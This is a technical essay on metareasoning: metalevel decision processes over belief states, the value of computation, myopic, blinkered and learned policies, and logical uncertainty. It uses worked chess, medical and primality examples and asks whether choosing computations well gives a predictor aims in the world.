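# Metalevel decision processes over belief states, and whether the epistemic value of computation is a goal about the world

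## Why deciding what to compute is a decision problem

Metareasoning, a topic in artificial intelligence and decision theory, is reasoning about which reasoning to do. Its premise is that calculation takes time, so anyone with a hard problem and a deadline has to leave most possible calculations undone.

A chess program has ten seconds to make its move and is considering two candidates. One is a quiet exchange of pieces, which leads to a position the program can assess fairly well. The other is a rook sacrifice, which probably wins if the attack behind it is sound and probably loses if it isn't. The program can follow the attack a few moves deeper, look harder at the exchange, examine another move it has so far ignored, or play at once and save the time for later in the game.

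Choosing between the exchange and the sacrifice is the object-level decision. Choosing which line to examine next, and when to stop examining and move, is the metalevel decision. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) likewise distinguishes object-level decisions about actions in the real world from metalevel decisions about which deliberative computations to run. A computation here is any step that takes time or other resources and returns a result that changes the program's beliefs, such as following a line of play three moves deeper or playing out a random game from the current position.

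Classical game programs barely have a metalevel, because their designers decide in advance how the program will search. The program explores lines in a fixed order to a fixed depth and skips branches that cannot affect the result. Hay and colleagues object that this wastes effort on both unpromising and predictable lines. Searching a predictable line further is wasteful even if the move looks excellent, because the extra search would almost certainly not change which move the program chooses.

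### Pricing a single computation

To compare the value of searching for another second with the value of saving that second, the program needs a common scale, which decision theory provides.

Probability here means degree of belief. Suppose the program assigns a probability of 0.5 to the attack being sound. The rules of chess already determine whether it is sound, so the 0.5 describes only the program's uncertainty.

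Expected utility is the average of how good the outcomes are, weighted by their probabilities. Ignoring draws, a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. If the attack has a 50% chance of being sound, and the sacrifice wins 90% of the time when it is sound and 10% of the time when it is not, the sacrifice has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. If the exchange has an expected utility of 0.6, a program that had to move now should exchange. Ranking options this way is justified by a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which Horvitz (1987) summarises in *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints*. By this theorem, anyone whose choices satisfy a short list of consistency axioms behaves as though they attached a utility to each outcome and maximised expected utility.

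Bayesian updating is the rule for revising a degree of belief after a new result. Suppose the program gives the attack a 0.5 probability of being sound and can run a quick simulation that comes out favourable 80% of the time if the attack is sound and 20% of the time if it is not. Before the run, the probability that the attack is sound and the result is favourable is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the probability that the attack is unsound and the result is favourable is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The probability that the attack is sound therefore rises to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8 after a favourable result and falls to 0.2 after an unfavourable one.

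The last idea is the value of information, which the decision analyst Ronald Howard introduced in 1966. It is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. *The Value of Information in War* gives the example of a day with a 10% chance of heavy rain, when going without an umbrella risks ruining a $500 suit, an expected loss of $50. If an umbrella costs $20, it is better to buy one. A perfect forecast would let the suit's owner buy one only on rainy days, at an expected cost of $2, so the forecast is worth up to $18.

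The chess program's simulation is a kind of forecast, and we can calculate its value in the same way. Half the time the result is favourable, which raises the probability that the sacrifice is sound to 0.8 and the sacrifice's value to 0.74, so the program switches to it. The other half of the time the program stays with the exchange, which has a value of 0.6. The average is 0.67, compared with 0.6 for moving at once, so the simulation is worth 0.07 if the program moves straight after it. If the clock time it uses lowers the chance of winning later in the game by 0.01, the program should run it. A simulation whose result could not change the move would be worth nothing, however much information it gave about the position.

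If computation were free, the program could run everything and would face no metalevel problem. In *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, Wheeler calls it Bayesian lore that a rational decision maker never turns down free information, with apparent exceptions attributed to some hidden cost of learning, whereas the cost of computation is explicit.

### Why one price is not enough

Evaluating computations one at a time soon leads to mistakes. Suppose the simulation comes out unfavourable and the probability of soundness drops to 0.2. The program could run a second, independent simulation with the same error rates, but a favourable result would only bring the probability back to 0.5, at which the exchange is still the better move. The second simulation therefore can't change the decision by itself, and evaluated alone it is a loss of 0.01. But two favourable results in a row would raise the probability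 to 0.8 and justify the sacrifice, a gain of 0.14 over the exchange. Starting from 0.2, this happens with probability 0.16, so the expected gain is about 0.022. The plan to run a second simulation, and a third only if the second is favourable, uses about 0.013 worth of computation on average, so it is worth carrying out even though its first step alone is not.

So the program needs a rule for the whole sequence, and the standard tool for that is the Markov decision process. It consists of states, which are the situations a system can be in; actions available in each state; transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state given the current state and action; and rewards. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything from the past that is relevant to the future. For example, a battery-powered delivery robot could have the states "full" and "low" and the actions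 "deliver" and "recharge". Delivering from "full" sometimes leaves the battery low. The robot gets a point for each parcel and a large penalty for running flat in the street. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, such as "deliver when full, recharge when low". An optimal policy has the highest expected total reward from every state.

Metareasoning research uses the same framework, with beliefs in place of the robot's battery levels. In a metalevel decision process, the states are belief states, meaning the probabilities the system holds given the results of all computations so far. The actions are computations, plus one action that stops computing. Each computation carries a small penalty, and when the system stops, it receives a reward that depends on the decision or prediction it then makes. During its ten seconds, the chess program moves through belief states, from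 0.5 to 0.2 and perhaps back up.

### The history up to 2012

Howard's idea took about four decades to develop into the present form of that formulation. His theory covered information from any source. In 1968 J. E. Matheson applied it to analysis itself, treating a Monte Carlo run or a numerical calculation as something a decision maker might buy before choosing. Hay and colleagues credit Matheson with observing that decision theory can also formulate and solve the metalevel problem. In the same year, the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed that a chess program could control its search this way.

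Good also introduced the terms Type I and Type II rationality. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) defines Type I rationality as consistency with the axioms of decision theory regardless of the resources reasoning uses, and Type II rationality as behaviour that takes those resources into account. Type I rationality is close to that of the "economic man" in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, who has complete information about the options, perfect foresight of the consequences and the means to solve the resulting optimisation problem. Horvitz and colleagues date Good's distinction to a 1952 paper, but Hay and colleagues date the term "Type II rationality" to after 1968. They also define the term more strictly, reserving it for agents that solve the metalevel problem optimally before they act.

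Eric Horvitz, then at Stanford, made the idea a working method during the 1980s. He split the value of a computation into an object-related part, the worth of the best action or result it makes available, and an inference-related part, the loss caused by the reasoning itself. That loss comes mostly from delay, but it can also come from other things, such as a physician's inability to follow the machine's rationale. The net value of a computation is the increase in the first part minus the increase in the second.

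The worked example in the 1989 paper is medical. A 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing. She may be in mild distress or in respiratory failure, and the system must recommend for or against a mechanical ventilator. An unnecessary ventilator can mean a long hospital stay and a risk of fatal pneumonia, but she could go into cardiac arrest if she needs one and doesn't get it. The utilities of the four possible outcomes determine a threshold probability of respiratory failure above which treatment is the better choice. However, computing the exact probability from a large network of medical propositions takes time, and if she is in respiratory failure, every second of delay makes the treatment less valuable.

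Horvitz and colleagues therefore have the system hold a probability distribution over the answer it would reach if it finished the calculation. They use this distribution to define an expected value of computation. For each belief state the system might reach after some further computing time, they calculate the utility of the best decision, accounting for the cost of the delay. The expected value of computation is the probability-weighted average of these utilities minus the utility of the best decision available now. If it isn't positive for any amount of further time, the system should stop computing and act.

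They tried this on an intensive-care network of 37 nodes. Their algorithm broke the network into 144 simpler ones and, as it solved them, tightened an upper and a lower bound on the probability of interest. On a typical run, the gap between the bounds halved about every 36 seconds on a computer of the day. Solving all 144 networks at twelve seconds each would have taken close to half an hour. In the sample cases they examined, the decision threshold could be crossed well before the final answer was computed, as one would hope from the theory. They described the empirical work as preliminary.

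Working out the value of a computation is itself a computation, and Horvitz and colleagues concede that the overhead can be significant. They suggest looking for cases where a formula gives the value with little computation, and doing the more demanding analysis offline so that the running system only looks up the result. Practical remedies like these are probably the only kind available, since a system that had to evaluate every computation before running it, including the evaluations themselves, would never start.

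In work published between 1988 and 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald formulated the metalevel problem as a sequential one, with an explicit model of what each computation might return. *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3* (Liu, 1999), which summarizes part of their book *Do the Right Thing*, gives the ideal control rule: the program keeps running the computation with the highest value until every value is negative, then takes the action that currently looks best. The true values are out of reach, so Russell and Wefald had to approximate them. One shortcut was to estimate the value of each computation as if the program would act immediately after it. This shortcut fails in the chess example above, and Russell and Wefald themselves showed in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989) that it is untenable in general. Their program for the board game Othello nonetheless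 soundly beat a standard alpha-beta search, a classical program of the kind described earlier, while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs used the same function to evaluate positions, so the difference came from which positions they chose to examine.

A separate line of work began in 2006, when Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published UCT, a method for choosing which random playout to run next in a game search. UCT became the core of strong Go programs. It draws on the theory of bandit problems, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. Hay and colleagues found that UCT was not an approximate solution to Russell and Wefald's problem. The gambler loses money on every bad pull, while a program that simulates a bad move loses only time. Bandit methods therefore explore too few of the moves that currently look poor. They also have no rule for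 when to stop simulating and act.

The 2012 paper formulated the metalevel problem as a Markov decision process over the results of computations and proved several theorems about its optimal policies. It also tested the approach on 9×9 Go by modifying an existing program to choose playouts by estimated value of information at the first move of the search and by UCT further down. With 10,000 playouts per move, the modified program won up to 64% of its games against the UCT version. Hay's later *Principles of Metalevel Control* started with UCT as the metalevel policy for the board game Hex and used reinforcement learning to improve it. The trained policy beat UCT when the number of computations was small, so training can produce a good metalevel policy without a designer deriving it by hand.

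### What the best policy is after

A metalevel decision process rewards better beliefs, or better decisions made on those beliefs. Does its best policy want anything outside itself?

The formalism can be read as giving a system a goal about the world or as giving it only an epistemic one. An optimal metalevel policy selects actions for their later results, sometimes several steps ahead, and maximises a reward, which is how decision theorists usually describe an agent with goals. But in the chess program, every action except the last examines a position, and no piece moves until the program has finished examining them. The reward also varies between systems. For the ventilator system it is the expected outcome for a patient, while for a system that only reports a probability it might be the accuracy of the report.

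Non-agentic predictors are systems meant to answer questions without pursuing aims of their own. One example is Scientist AI, proposed by the research organisation LawZero. A capable predictor still has to choose what to compute, so it matters to designers of these systems whether choosing well already gives a system aims in the world. If it does, they cannot build a capable predictor that is not also an agent.

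## The metalevel decision process defined and solved

Whether the best metalevel policy has aims outside the system depends on what the process rewards and what its actions can affect, so the definition has to be exact. Hay and colleagues begin with a probability model of the choice. The system has k options, whose utilities (U₁ to Uₖ) it doesn't know and therefore treats as random variables. It also has a list of possible computations, each a random variable whose value is the result the computation would return if run. A joint probability distribution connects results to utilities, so a winning chess playout, for example, raises the expected utility of the move it began with. The list of computations can be infinite, because a program can always run one more playout.

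Charging a cost c for each computation turns this model into a Markov decision process:

- The states are the possible sequences of results so far, starting with the empty sequence, plus one end state.
- The actions are the computations still available, plus a stop action, written ⊥.
- Running a computation adds its result to the sequence. Each result has the probability that the model assigns to it given the earlier results.
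- Each computation earns −c. Stopping in state s earns max μᵢ(s), where μᵢ(s) is the expected utility of option i given the results in s. This is the highest posterior mean.

The last item assumes that the system takes whichever option looks best when it stops. It also makes the reward for stopping the system's own estimate of that option's value at that moment, regardless of how the option turns out. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) point out in *Learning to select computations* that, with an unbiased model, this estimate has the same expected value as the actual reward and lower variance.

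Callaway and colleagues write the process as (B, A, T, r), where B is the set of belief states, A the actions, T the transition probabilities and r the rewards. A belief state is a probability distribution over the unknown parameters of the problem, and the reward for ⊥ is the expected utility of the best course of action under current beliefs. A course of action can be a plan with many steps, so this formulation covers planning as well as single choices. They specify that computations have no external effects, and no computation can alter the fixed penalty for computing.

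Histories and beliefs are often equivalent as states. If the results are successes and failures in identical trials, the number of each determines the belief state, regardless of order. If no such summary exists, the full history still serves as the state.

### The Bellman equation

The standard way to solve a Markov decision process is to work backwards from its end. The value of a belief state b, written V(b), is the expected total reward from b onwards under the best policy. It satisfies an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

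V(b) = max { r(b, ⊥), max over C of [ −cost(C) + E V(b′) ] }

C is a computation, b′ is the belief state after its result, and E averages over the possible results. The first term is the reward for stopping now. The second is the value of the best computation, assuming the system continues optimally afterwards.

Tuisov (2027), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, a paper released in July 2026, gives this equation in terms of losses to be minimised. It also gives a version for a hard budget, such as a fixed number of playouts. There the state includes the remaining budget m, and only computations that fit within it are allowed:

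V(b, m) = max { r(b, ⊥), max over C with cost(C) ≤ m of E V(b′, m − cost(C)) }

Computing no longer lowers the reward in this version, but every unit spent is unavailable later.

The net value of computation (VOC) of C is the bracketed term in the first equation minus r(b, ⊥). Stopping is optimal exactly when no computation has a positive net VOC. The myopic VOC replaces V(b′) with r(b′, ⊥), as though the system had to stop after this one result. Before the cost of C is subtracted, the myopic VOC is never negative, because the system can ignore the result and choose as it would have without it. All of these values depend on the terminal reward. For example, if the system reports a probability and earns a logarithmic score, the myopic VOC before costs equals the information gain.

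### A worked example

Suppose a system must choose between a safe option with utility 1/2 and a risky one whose utility is 1 with unknown probability θ and 0 otherwise. At the start, every value of θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Each simulation of the risky option succeeds with probability θ. After s successes and f failures, the system's estimate of θ is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). This is both the expected utility of the risky option and the probability that the next simulation succeeds.

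Before any simulation the estimate is 1/2, so stopping is worth 1/2. The first simulation succeeds with probability 1/2. If it succeeds, the estimate rises to 2/3 and the system takes the risky option. If it fails, the estimate falls to 1/3 and the system takes the safe option, which is worth 1/2. The expected value after one simulation is therefore ½ × 2/3 + ½ × 1/2 = 7/12, and the myopic value of the simulation is 7/12 − 1/2 = 1/12, or about 0.083.

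Suppose each simulation subtracts 0.05 from the total. The first simulation then has a net value of 0.033, which raises the total from 0.5 to 0.533. If it succeeds, a second success, with probability 2/3, would raise the estimate to 3/4, and a failure would lower it to 1/2. The average is 2/3, the same as before the second simulation. Even after the failure, the risky option is no worse than the safe one, so neither result would improve the choice. A second simulation could therefore help only by leading to a third after one success and one failure. The estimate would then be 1/2 again, and a third simulation would move it to 3/5 or 2/5, for an expected gain of ½ × (3/5 − 1/2) = 1/20, which equals the 0.05 subtracted for running it. The same reasoning applies if the first simulation fails. The optimal policy is therefore to simulate once, for a total of 0.533.

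Now let each simulation cost c = 0.01. After one success, the myopic value of the next simulation is still zero. But the system can plan to run a second simulation and, only if it fails, a third. The third is needed with probability 1/3 and gains 1/20 when run, so the plan gains 1/60 on average. Its expected cost is c + c/3 = 4c/3. The plan beats stopping when 4c/3 is less than 1/60, or equivalently when c is below 1/80 (0.0125). At c = 0.01 its net value is about 0.003.

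Working backwards through all the states gives the full policy for c = 0.01. The same decisions apply if successes and failures trade places.

| Results so far | Estimate of θ | Gain from one more simulation, before cost | Optimal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/12 | Simulate |
| 1 success | 2/3 | 0 | Simulate |
| 2 successes | 3/4 | 0 | Stop |
| 1 success, 1 failure | 1/2 | 1/20 | Simulate |
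| 2 successes, 1 failure | 3/5 | 0 | Simulate |
| 3 successes, 1 failure | 2/3 | 0 | Stop |
| 2 successes, 2 failures | 1/2 | 1/28 | Simulate |
| 3 successes, 2 failures | 4/7 | 0 | Stop |

This policy runs at most five simulations and 2.8 on average, for a net value of 0.577. A policy based on the myopic value would stop after one simulation, for a net value of 0.573. The loss is small here, but it can be much larger in other problems.

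### How long an optimal policy computes

Hay and colleagues prove that the expected number of computations under an optimal policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by c. The value of perfect information is what the system would gain from learning all the utilities before choosing. Computing cannot gain more than this, and an optimal policy never does worse than stopping at once, so c times the expected number of computations cannot exceed the value of perfect information. In the example, learning θ exactly would be worth 1/8, so at c = 0.01 the bound is 12.5 simulations, well above the actual average of 2.8.

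This limits only the average. Hay and colleagues give an example in which an optimal policy sometimes computes for longer than the decision is worth. The safe option is still worth 1/2, and θ is either 1/3 or 2/3 with equal probability. Each success doubles the odds in favour of 2/3 and each failure halves them, so only the difference between the number of successes and failures matters. If each simulation costs 0.005, for example, the optimal policy continues until that difference reaches two in either direction. When the counts are equal, the chance that they will be equal again after two more simulations is 4/9 (Hay and colleagues print 1/3, which appears to be a slip). The system is then back in its initial belief state, and since it can't recover the cost of earlier simulations, it has the same reason to continue as before. It runs 3.6 simulations on average, but there is no maximum.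 In about one in 650 decisions, the total cost of the simulations exceeds what perfect information would have been worth.

With a uniform prior, the number of simulations worth running is limited, because the most a new result can change the estimate shrinks as results accumulate. If the safe option is worth λ, a single simulation after n earlier ones gains at most λ(1 − λ)/(n + 3). Once that falls below c, it stays below. The optimal policy therefore runs at most λ(1 − λ)/c − 3 simulations. For λ = 1/2, this is two at c = 0.05 and 22 at c = 0.01. The bound is loose, but it gives the process a last stage from which to work backwards.

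That argument relies on two theorems about the myopic policy, which computes only when some single computation is worth its cost. First, whenever the myopic policy computes, the optimal policy does too, because stopping now cannot be optimal if running one computation and then stopping is better. The converse fails in the example at c = 0.01 after one success. Second, if the myopic policy would stop in the current state and in every state the system could still reach, the optimal policy also stops. Roughly, any plan that kept computing would end with a computation that was not worth its cost. Removing that computation improves the plan, and the same argument then removes the one before it.

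### Why there is no simple ranking

An index policy would be convenient because it scores each option using only the system's information about that option, and always examines the one with the highest score. John Gittins proved in 1979 that index policies are optimal for a large class of bandit problems, the slot-machine problems behind UCT.

For metalevel problems they can fail with as few as three options. In Hay and colleagues' counterexample, option 1 is worth −1.5 or 1.5 and option 2 is worth 0.25 or 1.75, each with equal probability. Option 3 has a known value λ. Examining option 1 or 2 reveals its exact value and subtracts 0.2 from the total payoff.

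If λ is 0.25 or less, examining option 1 first is worth 1.05 and examining option 2 first is worth 1.0125. If λ is 1, the values are 1.1375 and 1.2, respectively, so the order reverses. Stopping at once is worth 1 in both cases. Options 1 and 2 are the same in both cases, so scores computed from each option alone could not produce both orders.

Comparison with an older problem explains the reversal. In 1979 the economist Martin Weitzman studied a searcher who opens closed boxes, each at a cost, and keeps the best prize. He showed that an index policy is optimal if the searcher must open a box before taking it. A box's index is the number τ for which the prize's expected excess over τ equals the cost of opening the box. In the three-option example the indices are 1.1 for option 1 and 1.35 for option 2, so Weitzman's rule examines option 2 first. But a system reasoning about a choice can take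 an option without examining it. When λ is low, it does better to examine option 1 first and, if that turns out badly, take option 2 without examining it, which saves the examination cost of 0.2. When λ = 1, taking option 2 without examining it is no better than taking the safe option, so this saving disappears and Weitzman's order is right again.

Allowing an option to be chosen without inspection makes the problem much harder. Fu, Li and Liu (2022), in *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, prove that finding an optimal policy is NP-hard, so no efficient method for doing so is known. They also give a polynomial-time method that gets as close to the optimum as desired, though it takes longer as the tolerance shrinks. *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2022) independently gives such a method. Near-optimal control is therefore feasible in principle, at least for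 this restricted problem.

### The cost of solving the process, and the regress

Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, illustrate the difficulty with a prospecting robot. It can dig for gold worth 5 at site A (probability 1/8), silver worth 3 at site B (1/2) or copper worth 2 at site C (1/2), or it can stay put and get 1. The silver test takes three hours and the copper test takes two, and both are always right. The gold test also takes two hours but is sometimes wrong. With five hours for tests, the best plan is to test for silver first. If there is silver, the robot should then test for gold, because copper is worth less than silver. Otherwise it should test for copper.

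With three sites this is easy to solve. With many options, just deciding which to test first is NP-hard, even when each option allows only one test with two possible results. When the system must choose among tests that help identify the state of the world, the problem is PSPACE-hard, which computer scientists believe is harder still.

Lin (2015), in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, proves that if each step of thinking runs one instruction of a known planning algorithm, solving the metalevel problem takes at most polynomially longer than running the planner. But the proof constructs the metalevel problem by running the planner to the end, which already solves the original problem. Lin concludes that optimal metareasoning is impractical because it takes appreciably longer than the planning it is supposed to control. The system must therefore decide how to divide its time between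 metareasoning and planning, which is a third decision problem that also takes time to solve, and so on without end.

Economists and philosophers had encountered this regress long before. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, quotes the statistician Leonard Savage on a person betting on a remote digit of π. Expected utility theory requires this person to compute the digit, even if computing it costs more than they could win. Savage asked whether a theory that accounted for the cost of thinking would lead to paradox.

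Lipman answers that it need not. He starts with an agent's possible actions and adds the procedures for deciding among them, then the procedures for deciding among those procedures, and so on. The finite stages may never reach a set of options that already includes every way of resolving the agent's uncertainty about that same set, but Lipman proves that continuing the sequence beyond them always does. The agent then takes the option it perceives as best. It doesn't have to think through the sequence, which is a device for the modeler. The proof shows that optimal deliberation is a coherent idea, but it gives no procedure that a machine could run.

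Conlisk was more sceptical in *Why Bounded Rationality?* (1996). He calls the original problem P, and the problem that also accounts for the resources needed to solve P, F(P). The regress runs P, F(P), F(F(P)) and so on. Conlisk sees no reason to expect that such sequences often converge, or that the limit would describe any real decision maker. He recommends that economists stop at F(P), but admits this may be only a convenience. Someone who cannot solve P has no obvious way to solve F(P), which is often more complicated. Philosophers still discuss the regress. Thorstad treats it as one of the two paradoxes in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, and one of the strategies he reviews is to weaken the norms of rationality themselves.

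A metalevel decision process is a version of F(P). Its optimal policy is therefore an ideal whose definition ignores the computation needed to find it, and almost any working system will follow an approximation that takes less computation to find.

### Myopic and blinkered policies

All practical methods stop the regress with a rule that is fixed in advance and takes little computation. The system applies this rule without deliberating about whether to use it.

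The myopic policy is the simplest such rule. Lin's planner treats each step of computation as its last, but it repeats the calculation at the next step, so it can continue. This worked well in Lin's experiments even though the assumption is false. *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS* (2020) extends the idea to tree search, using estimates that give lower and upper bounds on the value of each move. It proves that, under certain assumptions, always choosing the computation with the highest estimated value is optimal in the long run.

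Tolpin and Shimony (2009), in *Semi-Myopic Sensing Plans for Value Optimization*, construct a case in which the myopic policy fails badly. One item has a known value, and the system can measure the other only very noisily. A single measurement has negative net value, so the myopic policy stops immediately. But the value added by each further measurement rises until the third and then falls, and several in a row would be worthwhile. Tolpin and Shimony had encountered this problem while tuning industrial imaging machines, where the myopic policy almost never measured the most uncertain items, even those likely to prove best after enough measurements.

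Their remedy, the blinkered policy, looks any number of steps ahead but only along one option at a time. In Hay and colleagues' version, it takes each option in turn and solves a problem like the worked example, with that option as the risky one and the best of the others as the safe one. It then runs the first computation of the best plan it finds. Its estimate of the value of each computation always lies between the myopic estimate and the true value. The policy is optimal in the worked example because only one option is uncertain, but it leaves out the value of plans that examine several options.

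In Tolpin and Shimony's simulations with two items and up to five measurements, the blinkered policy reduced average regret by as much as 0.30 compared with the myopic policy, out of a largest possible improvement of 0.5. Regret is the difference between the best item's utility and the utility obtained after costs. But with four items, the blinkered policy did very slightly worse in two of the sixteen settings. Hay and colleagues compared several policies over 1,000 trials on problems with 25 options, and the blinkered policy had significantly lower regret than all the others.

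Hay and colleagues' blinkered policy needs a prior distribution for each option, and they had none for Go, so they used upper limits on the value of a playout that hold for any distribution. They modified the program Pachi and tested it with 5,000 to 15,000 playouts per move, running each experiment 1,000 times. The modified program stopped thinking when no playout was worth more than a threshold and saved the unused playouts for later moves. The 64% win rate came at 10,000 playouts. With fewer, stopping early led to poor moves, and with more, the saved playouts added little. They calibrated the threshold against the same opponent, a strong version of Pachi but not the strongest, so 64% probably overstates the method's benefit somewhat.

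### Learned policies

A system can also learn its metalevel policy in advance, for example by Bayesian metalevel policy search, which Callaway and colleagues introduced. The method is based on the fact that the true value of a computation, before costs, lies between its myopic value and the value of perfect information. In the worked example at c = 0.01, after one success, the myopic value is 0 and perfect information is worth 0.042. The optimal policy gains 0.021, about halfway between the two.

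To estimate the value of a computation, the method takes a weighted average of its myopic value, the value of perfect information about all parameters, and the value of perfect information about only the parameters relevant to that computation, then subtracts a weighted cost. An optimiser tries different weights on many practice problems and keeps the ones that yield the most reward. This computationally intensive search finishes before the system faces a real decision.

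Callaway and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of problem. In the simplest, the system could make up to 29 observations before predicting a yes-or-no outcome. The learned policy came within 5.2% of the optimum for every observation penalty tested, and it beat the myopic policy by 7% to 36% where more than one observation was worthwhile.

The next test used the same kind of problem as the worked example, with two to five uncertain options and up to 24 simulations. The optimal policy earned 0.660 on average, the blinkered policy 0.656, the learned policy 0.654 and the myopic policy 0.60. A standard deep reinforcement-learning network earned 0.58, despite training on far more problems, and a policy that always computed as much as possible earned 0.20.

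The last test was planning a route through a branching tree, where each computation revealed the reward at one point. For small trees, the learned policy reached 98.4% of the optimum. For larger trees, finding the optimum would have taken well over six hours, so Callaway and colleagues could compare the approximations only with each other. Across all tree sizes, the learned policy earned 0.392 per step, an adapted blinkered policy earned 0.368, and the myopic policy earned 0.307.

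Callaway and colleagues also tested whether metareasoning is worth the time it takes. In their hypothetical emergency, a manager has 24 hours to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate before a tornado. The penalty is 1 for evacuating a city and 20 for failing to evacuate one that is badly hit. Each weather simulation covers one city and takes between 15 minutes and 16 hours. The learned policy took one to three milliseconds to choose the next simulation. Even when they counted each choice as taking 3.6 seconds, the policy lost time for at most one simulation. It made better evacuation decisions than spreading the simulations evenly over the cities, whatever the simulation length. The test favors metareasoning, since almost any amount of it would take little time compared with simulations this slow.

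The method assumes that the system has an exact model of what its own computations do, and calculating the exact value of perfect information takes time that grows exponentially with the number of unknown parameters. Learned metalevel policies in general are also hard for people to interpret. *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies* (Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder, 2021) presents an algorithm that turns these policies into flowcharts. People who followed the flowcharts made significantly better decisions in three large experiments.

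Recent systems build such rules into neural networks. *When to Plan* (2026) trains a policy that chooses throughout a task between a fast reactive controller and slower planning. *DeepJEPA* (2026) applies the myopic rule inside a world model, a network that predicts the consequences of possible actions. The network can refine each prediction up to four times, and a learned component stops it when the expected improvement falls below a threshold. That component is trained on how much each refinement reduces prediction error, a proxy for the quality of the final decision.

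## What the belief states are beliefs about

Every method described so far treats the result of a computation as a random variable, even when the rules of chess or arithmetic allow only one result. The model assigns positive probability to several results because the program hasn't done the calculation yet. As Tuisov puts it, the probabilities represent the uncertainty of an algorithm with limited resources, and the problem itself need not be random.

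*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) calls this logical uncertainty and contrasts it with empirical uncertainty. Suppose we know a computer's program but not its output. If the input depends on a coin toss we didn't see, our uncertainty is empirical, and no amount of thinking will remove it. If the program reports whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd, our uncertainty is logical, and we can remove it just by working out the digit.

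Most real problems involve uncertainty about both the world and the results of computation. In the ventilator system of Horvitz and colleagues, one uncertainty is whether the patient is in respiratory failure. Another, until the system finishes computing, is what probability its medical network gives to respiratory failure. More computing resolves only the second uncertainty.

A cleaner example is whether a particular odd number N with 100 digits is prime. About one in 115 odd numbers of this size is prime, so a program that knows nothing else about N can reasonably start at 1/115, or 0.9%. It can then run a test that Michael Rabin published in 1980, one of the early probabilistic tests cited in Gaifman's *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004). The test picks a smaller number at random and uses it in a short calculation with N. A prime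 always passes. A composite number passes for at most a quarter of the possible picks, and for simplicity we can assume exactly a quarter. If N fails, the probability that it is prime drops to 0. If N passes, the probability rises to 4/118, or 3.4%, and after ten passes in a row it is about 99.99%. Whether N is prime never changed, and the program observed nothing outside itself.

### Logical omniscience

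Standard probability theory does not allow the 0.9%. One of its axioms, as listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, gives every logical truth a probability of 1. So if A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A. If N is prime, its primality follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so anyone who is certain of those axioms must be certain that N is prime. The assumption that a reasoner knows every consequence of what it believes is called logical omniscience.

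A logically omniscient program would know the result of every deterministic calculation in advance, so running one would have no value and metareasoning would have nothing to reason about. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a reasoner of this kind, a video-game player called Alexei who can hold the whole game in his head. He may be unsure which game he is playing, but he knows how each possible game would respond to any button. He can have reasons to gather information, since it helps him rule out games, but he never has a reason to change how he thinks.

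I. J. Good recognised the problem by 1950 and proposed a weaker consistency requirement for limited reasoners. He later wrote of "evolving" probabilities, which change through thinking, without new evidence. His chess program needs such probabilities because the position stays the same while the program searches.

Ian Hacking's *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967) revisits the main argument for the probability axioms, which is that anyone whose beliefs violate them is open to a Dutch book. A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look fair to the person taking them but together lose money in every possible case. However, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues note in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) that a bookmaker who knows one logical fact that the bettor doesn't can always construct one. For example, if N is composite, a bettor who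 pays 0.9 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if N is prime loses in every logically possible case.

Hacking's remedy is to count a case as possible for a person unless that person knows it to be false. The bettor on N is then less well informed than the bookmaker rather than irrational, like someone betting on a race that the bookmaker has already watched. This diagnosis seems right, but it leaves open which probabilities a reasoner should hold before having the proof, and a metalevel policy needs those probabilities.

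Logical induction is the most developed attempt to assign probabilities to mathematical sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues treat each sentence as a share that pays a dollar if the sentence is true, and the reasoner's probability for it as the share's price on a given day. A slow theorem prover outputs more results over time. Traders whose strategies can be computed in polynomial time buy and sell at the posted prices. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

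This condition has many consequences. For instance, prices must converge, because a trader could otherwise profit forever by buying low and selling high. If nobody has a fast way to predict distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" must approach ten cents. Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that meets the condition by simulating an economy of traders and setting each day's prices so that none of them can exploit the market. They acknowledge that the algorithm is impractical. It uses resources inefficiently, and its guarantees hold only in the long run. It also has no method for selecting which computations to run, so the theory describes belief states but provides no metalevel policy.

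Metalevel decision processes need much less. In the small probability model of Hay and colleagues, the system is a perfect Bayesian. It is ignorant only of what the model leaves out, which is the chess or arithmetic that determines the results. For N, the model has two hypotheses and a pass rate for each. This simplification requires someone to supply the distribution. In the primality example, two theorems supply it, but most systems have to rely on rough estimates of how their own computations tend to turn out.

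### Learning by computing and learning by acting

Two other standard models also have beliefs as states. In a partially observable Markov decision process, the system cannot see the true state of its surroundings and infers it from imperfect observations. Suppose a bearing in a factory machine may be worn. The operator can listen to the machine for clues or replace the bearing, which changes the hidden state. The bearing can also wear out on its own, so after each step the operator must update their beliefs to account for what they heard and how the bearing may have changed.

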